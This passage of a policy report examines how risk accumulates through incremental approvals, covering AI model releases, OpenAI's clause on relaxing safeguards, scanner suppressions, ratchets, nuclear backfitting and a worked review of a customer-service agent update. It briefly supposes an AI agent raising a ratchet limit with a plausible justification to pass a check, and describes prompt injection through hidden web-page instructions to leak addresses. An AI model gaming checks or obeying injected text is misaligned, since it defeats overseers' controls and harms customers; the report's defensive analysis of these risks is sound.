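If A is already available, releasing B adds only half a percentage point. The company that makes B could reasonably argue that withholding it would deprive many researchers and businesses of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers, who would use A. The same argument applies to safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that pays for such measures when its competitors don't may lose customers to them without making attacks any less likely.

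This argument depends on A being a true substitute for B. If B is cheaper or easier to use, more people may misuse it. It also depends on A remaining available. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but if B is an open-weight model, its release makes the risk permanent. Withdrawing A after B's release would lower the risk only from 5.5% to 5%.

By then, each company could say that its model adds just half a point, even though the two together add 4.5. People responsible for two equally good routes into a customer database could make the same excuse.

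Risk can also creep up because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose models become unacceptably dangerous at a score of 100, the best available model scores 60, and companies consider a release safe if it scores no more than 5 points above the best existing model. After eight releases, the best score could reach 100. If four companies took turns, each would have raised it by 10 points in total, and each could correctly say that its latest model had made little difference.

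Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels of capability even if no single release is a clear leap. They also expected that even small open-source models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

Risk creep across companies is harder to stop than risk creep in one company's medical device. A regulator can require a manufacturer to compare every update with its first approved model. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" test probably has a similar effect because it ties exempted models to a fully assessed one. But no company can choose the reference point for all its competitors, and refusing to release its own model wouldn't stop the others from releasing theirs.

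### Relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows for this situation. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI stated that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set these conditions:

- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
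- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

The clause has become more important since then. When OpenAI published the framework, it had found that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Relaxing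 the safeguards on such a model could do far more damage than relaxing them on a model from early 2025.

OpenAI required stronger safeguards in response to Astra's abilities. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it still applied the framework to Astra. But Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause on competitors may change.

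The conditions only partly address the objection about creep. The first one prevents OpenAI from lowering its standards because of a rumour or because a competitor's model merely looks impressive. That matters because a mistaken adjustment could lead other companies to relax their safeguards.

The requirement to remain more protective also limits how far the process can go. Suppose companies could rate their safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's stood at 80 when a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards of 40. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 41 but not to 39. If every other company had the same rule, they might all end up just above 40, but the rule would not let them push one another any lower. But one careless company could still set the standard for everyone else, and another could lower it again.

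The condition on overall risk, which looks like the strongest protection, applies to each adjustment separately. An adjustment passes if it would not meaningfully increase the risk, given what the competitor has already done. Every adjustment in a long series could pass, just as every update to the scanning model did. The condition would protect against a gradual buildup of risk if OpenAI also added up all its adjustments since a fixed date and limited the total. OpenAI mentions no such limit in its summary of the clause.

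Public acknowledgement doesn't limit the risk directly, but it lets outsiders keep that count themselves if they know how much protection OpenAI gave up each time, and not only that it made an adjustment. Anthropic's commitment to acknowledge significant absolute risk is more useful here, because a government or a customer could learn that the total risk had become dangerous even though each company had added only a little.

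## What stops an inherited gap from being tolerated for good?

An inherited flaw often stays because nobody has to decide again whether to tolerate it. The remedies described here force a new decision, for instance on a fixed date, when somebody edits the code around the flaw, or when new evidence appears. Software teams and nuclear regulators use several of these remedies, but evidence on how well they work is limited.

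### Suppressions that expire

A suppression is an instruction to a scanner to stop reporting a finding. A baseline file can suppress thousands of findings at once, usually without explanation. A team can instead require each suppression to have a reason, an owner responsible for the flaw, and an expiry date. After that date the scanner reports the finding again, and the team must fix the flaw or renew the suppression.

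AgentShield, a scanner for add-ons to AI agents, has most of these features. According to AgentShield's *Suppressions*, a user must give a reason for suppressing a finding and may add an expiry date, after which the finding can block changes again. The documented command has no field for an owner, so a team would have to put the owner's name in the reason.

The security company Snyk also makes the expiry date optional. Its web interface shows who chose to ignore an issue, though that person may not be the one who should fix it. Snyk's *Ignore issues* warns that if the date in the tool's settings file is in the wrong format, the scanner will ignore the issue indefinitely. A typo can therefore make a three-month exemption permanent. The scanner would be safer if it reported any issue whose date it couldn't read.

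Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, where programmers write comments in the code to silence a scanner called Pylint. In the ten projects they examined closely, the number of suppressions generally grew over time. Programmers removed many within a year, but some from April 2015 were still in one project in August 2023.

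About half (50.8%) of the 1,873 suppressions in those ten projects no longer silenced anything. For example, a programmer might have fixed the problem and forgotten to delete the comment. These leftovers can later silence a warning that nobody has seen. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression, useless or not, came to hide additional warnings, at least 184 in total.

Only 0.5% of the suppressions in the 46 projects concerned security, and many were about naming and style, so these figures may not apply to serious flaws. The figures also don't show whether expiry dates help, because Pylint's suppression comments don't have them.

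Expiry dates can easily become a formality. If a team gives 2,000 old findings the same date, it will have to decide on all of them that day and will probably renew them all. Spreading the dates over 50 weeks would leave 40 decisions a week, and the team could start with the most serious flaws. Many of the findings will turn out to be false alarms or misunderstandings, which *Quieting the Static* (2023) also found among the reasons for suppressions in Java projects. The team needs a way to close such findings permanently, or it will keep rechecking them.

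Setting a date also doesn't protect against a change that makes the flaw dangerous sooner. Snyk recommends fixing even flaws that attackers can't exploit, because they may become exploitable later.

### Limits that only go down

A ratchet caps the number of old findings and lowers the cap whenever someone fixes one. Sardesai and Teton-Landis's *How we evolve code* describes the version used at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion keeps a file listing how many violations of each coding rule it permits in each part of its code. The number falls automatically when a developer fixes a violation. The system blocks any change that adds one, and raising the number requires approval.

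The automatic reduction matters. At Open edX, an online learning platform, developers had to lower the limit by hand, according to Open edX's *OEP-34* (2019). Suppose the limit is 1,000 and developers fix 100 violations without changing it. Other people could then add 100 new ones. (Open edX partly prevented this by also blocking violations in the lines that a developer changed.)

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, originally enforced the reduction strictly. ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* explains that once a developer fixes a recorded violation, the check fails until somebody deletes the old entry. Users asked for more flexibility, and ESLint (2025) announced an option to let the check pass with the old entries in place. This helps a developer who is busy with something else, but a team that leaves the option on permanently loses most of the ratchet's effect.

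The company Imbue makes a similar tool for both human and AI developers. Imbue's *Ratchets* states that limits "can only decrease over time", but the tool also has a command for raising them, with a justification in the commit message. An AI agent trying to get its change past the check could run this command and write a plausible justification. A team could prevent this by having a person approve every increase, as Notion does.

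Counting violations also ignores which ones they are. If a file is allowed five violations and a developer fixes one but adds another, the total is still five and the change passes, even if the new violation is much worse. A scanner that compares fingerprints would catch the new one, provided it matched the old ones correctly.

Notion has used its ratchet to remove several outdated patterns from its code, although Sardesai and Teton-Landis don't compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. A ratchet by itself doesn't make anyone fix the old code, so the count can stay at 200 forever. A team that wants to reach zero could lower the limit by 10 each month, which would take 20 months.

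### Making whoever edits a file clean it up

Another approach is to require anyone who changes a file to fix the old flaws in it. This makes some sense because the editor has already opened the file and may understand it. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) reports, as one lesson from Facebook and Google, that developers remove warnings gradually as they add or change code, not in bulk.

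LinkedIn tried to make fixing inherited violations compulsory. Ng's 2023 talk, *Road to Zero Lint Failures*, described a codebase with over 24,000 files and more than 7,000 violations of coding rules. LinkedIn began to block changes to files that contained violations. Developers under pressure to release something quickly asked for exemptions or avoided touching the old file by putting their new code elsewhere, such as in a new class.

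LinkedIn then made whoever proposed a new rule responsible for fixing all existing violations before the rule could block anyone's work. It also gave developers an updated list of violations and their owners, answered questions quickly and publicly thanked people who helped. In total, 55 people fixed over 6,000 violations. These changes were introduced together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

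Building codes have had the same difficulty. The New Jersey Uniform Construction Code used to require a renovated building to meet all the requirements for a new one if the work cost more than half of the building's replacement cost. This could force an owner to tear out a safe staircase because it was slightly too narrow. New Jersey replaced this rule with requirements that mostly depend on the type of work. *New Jersey Wins National Award For Rehabilitation Subcode* (New Jersey Governor's Office, 1999) reports that renovation in the state's five largest cities rose by 60% in 1998, the new code's first year, compared with 1.6% the year before.

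That is a large difference, but it comes from a press release about one year, and other things may have encouraged building in 1998. The figures also don't show whether the renovated buildings were as safe as they would have been under the old code.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) give an example from the electricity industry in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*. In 2000, Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a new design that would use less fuel and be more reliable. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that this was a major modification, which would have required new pollution controls. To avoid them, the company agreed not to run the plant harder than before, and so gave up part of the benefit of the new design.

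A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A developer could leave unrelated old flaws alone, but would have to deal with any flaw the change makes easier to reach or more harmful.

### Reviews that start again

A periodic review of the whole system includes everything that earlier reviewers accepted. Nuclear regulators in Europe require one at least every ten years. The EU's nuclear safety directive, as published on EU Monitor, requires a plant's operator to check that the plant complies with its current design basis and to look for further improvements, taking account of ageing, operating experience, recent research and new international standards.

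This is particularly important in France, where a reactor's licence has no end date. Every ten years the electricity company EDF must compare its plants with current standards and the state of the art, according to Umweltbundesamt, Austria's environment agency. Twenty reactors of one type are now approaching their fortieth year. The French regulator ASNR has set conditions for keeping them in operation and listed safety improvements that EDF must make. An old design can therefore stay in use, but its original approval isn't enough.

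Ten years between reviews would be far too long for an AI model. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, are closer to what is needed. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers. If the trust uses this power, it should be harder for the company to carry an old conclusion forward unexamined.

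A full review can fail if reviewers start with the baseline file of accepted flaws, because they may assume that somebody had a good reason to accept them. It would be better to run current tests on the whole system before consulting the file. Reviewers also need the authority to require repairs, or the review will produce another long list that people ignore.

### Exemptions with an end date

A sunset date ends an exemption automatically unless somebody renews it. American lawmakers didn't set one when they exempted old power plants from new standards in 1970. Air quality then improved more slowly than expected, which Bushnell and Wolfram say is part of why Congress added rules for modified plants in 1977.

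The main advantage of a sunset date is political, because the companies that benefit from an exemption have to win a vote to keep it. Otherwise, opponents have to win a vote to end it, which two American senators failed to do for power plants in 1998. The EU's AI Act sets such a date for public authorities' old high-risk systems, but not for private companies'.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what it is attached to. If lawmakers neglect an expiring exemption, protection increases, but if they neglect an expiring safety rule, its protection is lost. New Jersey puts expiry dates on rules too. Amendments to its renovation code took effect in March 2022 and expire in February 2029, according to the New Jersey Register's *Rehabilitation Subcode; Residential Reconstruction* (2022).

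Lawmakers can also postpone the deadline, as the EU did with its requirements for high-risk AI and Congress did for two versions of the 737 MAX. Companies that expect a postponement have little reason to prepare. Intermediate deadlines, such as one year for a repair plan and two for test results, could help because a regulator would see early which companies were doing nothing.

### When a regulator may reopen an old approval

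The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a detailed rule on backfitting, its term for imposing new requirements on existing plants. *Backfitting*, in the eCFR (a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of federal regulations), defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule, or a new interpretation of an old one, after a set date. For a plant with an operating licence, that is the date of the licence.

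Normally, the Commission can require a backfit only if a documented analysis shows both of these things:

- The backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security.
- The increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for that plant.

The analysis may cover the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and whether added complexity would affect safety. The increase in protection must be substantial, so a cheap change with a tiny benefit fails the test even if the benefit exceeds the cost.

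The cost test doesn't apply when the plant is violating its licence, the Commission's rules or its operator's written commitments, when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the Commission is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate. The NRC explains that these changes still count as backfits, but it has to justify them instead with a written evaluation of the purpose and the reason for the exception.

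If a plant doesn't provide adequate protection, the Commission must require a backfit. Suppose a study finds that a type of valve fails more often than engineers thought, and that replacing the valves in one plant would cost $30 million. If the plant is still adequately safe, the Commission has to weigh the benefit of replacing them against the cost. If it isn't, the Commission must require an improvement regardless of cost. The operator can ordinarily choose how to make the plant adequately safe, and can consider cost when choosing.

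The rule combines a test of the improvement with an absolute minimum. An owner's reliance on an old approval carries some weight, but only above that minimum. The exception for violations is also useful, because the owner of a plant that never met its original requirements has no claim to be spared the cost of meeting them now.

One weakness is that the rule gives no figure for adequate protection, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission must also act once it has concluded that protection is inadequate, but the rule doesn't make anyone look for the evidence, which has to come from periodic reviews and incident reports. The EU's Code of Practice for AI has a similar but much narrower provision, which gives a developer six months to respond when a reference model loses its status.

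### The dams and the salmon

A regulator that reopens an old approval still has to decide how to count existing harm. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered this question in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), a case about federal dams in the Columbia River basin.

Young salmon and steelhead have to pass several dams on their way to the sea, and many die. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species. In 2000, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that operating the dams as planned would jeopardise eight species unless the government took other measures to help the fish. A court found that some of those measures were too uncertain to rely on, and the Service had to reconsider its conclusion.

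In 2004 it concluded that the planned operations would not jeopardise any of the 13 protected species in the area. It hadn't found that the fish were doing better. It had changed the baseline:

1. It imagined the dams operating in the way that it considered best for the fish.
2. It treated some operations for irrigation, flood control and power as unavoidable, and so as part of the baseline.
3. It compared the planned operations with this imagined version, and looked at the wider condition of the fish only if the difference was appreciable.

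Most of the harm from the dams therefore no longer counted as an effect of the plan. The Ninth Circuit rejected this method. Congress had told the agencies to provide flood control and power but had left them considerable freedom over how, so they couldn't treat these operations as beyond their control. The judges also objected that the method would let a species die out through a series of modest steps, a "slow slide into oblivion" that the Act was meant to prevent. And the Service had to consider whether the fish could recover, as well as whether they would survive.

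The ruling did not make the agencies responsible for all past harm. The dams' existence remained part of the baseline, and an action could jeopardise a species only if it caused some new harm. An agency could still do something that helped a species without saving it completely. The judges used no numerical limit, but the invented example below roughly illustrates their reasoning, counting a 20% chance of extinction as jeopardy.

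| Chance of extinction before | After the action | Would the action be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Yes |
| 18% | 21% | No, it puts the species in jeopardy |
| 30% | 31% | No, it makes existing jeopardy worse |
| 30% | 28% | Yes, it reduces the jeopardy |

An incremental test with a margin of 5 points would allow all four actions. An absolute test with a limit of 20% would forbid the last one, although it helps the fish. In the notation used earlier, the court's approach is close to this rule:

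R(after) ≤ L, or R(after) ≤ R(before)

The decision interpreted the Act and its regulations as they stood in 2008, and it has no authority over AI. The Service got a year to rewrite its flawed opinion, which stayed in place meanwhile, according to CRITFC's *National Wildlife Federation v. NMFS, 524 F.3d 917 (9th Cir. 2008)*. The decision also didn't settle the dispute, and the parties were still in court over the dams in 2016.

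### One update to an agent

The example review below applies both tests to one change and adds an owner, a deadline and conditions for reopening the decision. The combination is an illustration made for this report, not an established procedure, and all the figures are invented.

The conversation logs of the customer-service agent discussed earlier have always included customers' home addresses. A developer proposes to let the agent search these logs so that it can look up what a customer said last month. Until now, an attacker would have needed a staff member's password to read the logs. With the new tool, an attacker might get the addresses by asking the agent for them, or by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

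The company's margin is 1 percentage point and its limit is a 2% chance per year of a serious leak.

| Option | Yearly risk | Change | Incremental test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 3% | 0 | Pass | Fail |
| Search everyone's conversations | 15% | +12 | Fail | Fail |
| Search only the current customer's conversations | 3.5% | +0.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Search only the current customer's conversations, and let fewer staff read the logs | 1.5% | −1.5 | Pass | Pass |

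A reviewer who used only the incremental test would approve the third option and leave customers with a risk of 3.5%. The absolute test shows that the current system is already too risky, so rejecting the update isn't enough, and a reviewer who uses both tests approves the fourth option.

The reviewer should also check that the repair isn't hiding a risky feature. Letting fewer staff read the logs would by itself reduce the risk to 1%, and the search tool would add half a percentage point, which is still within the margin.

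Neither measure removes the addresses from the logs, which would take about six weeks, so the reviewer records the old flaw:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old flaw | The logs contain customers' full addresses and have done since the agent's launch |
| Owner | The head of the logging team, by name |
| Repair and deadline | Remove the addresses from old and new logs by 22 January 2027 |
| Reason for waiting | The total risk is under the limit for now, and the repair takes six weeks |
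| New path to the flaw | Someone could use the agent to search another customer's conversations |
| Protection on that path | Ordinary code, not the model, restricts each search to the current customer |
| Reopen early if | A test gets around the restriction, another agent gains access to the logs, or an address leaks |
| If the team misses the deadline | The search tool switches off, and a senior manager outside the team must decide what to do about the logs |

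The last entry has two parts because switching off the tool would close the new path but leave the addresses where they were. The manager should be outside the team so that the people who are late can't give themselves more time.

After the company makes these changes, the next review should start from 1.5%, or from a lower figure once the team has removed the addresses. If it started from the original 3%, a later developer could let the figure rise back to 3% without failing the incremental test.

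The decision depends heavily on the estimate that a restricted search adds only half a point. If customers could easily get around the restriction, the true risk might be closer to the risk of searching everyone's conversations. Before release, somebody should try to make the agent reveal another customer's address, using logs structured like the real ones but with made-up customers.
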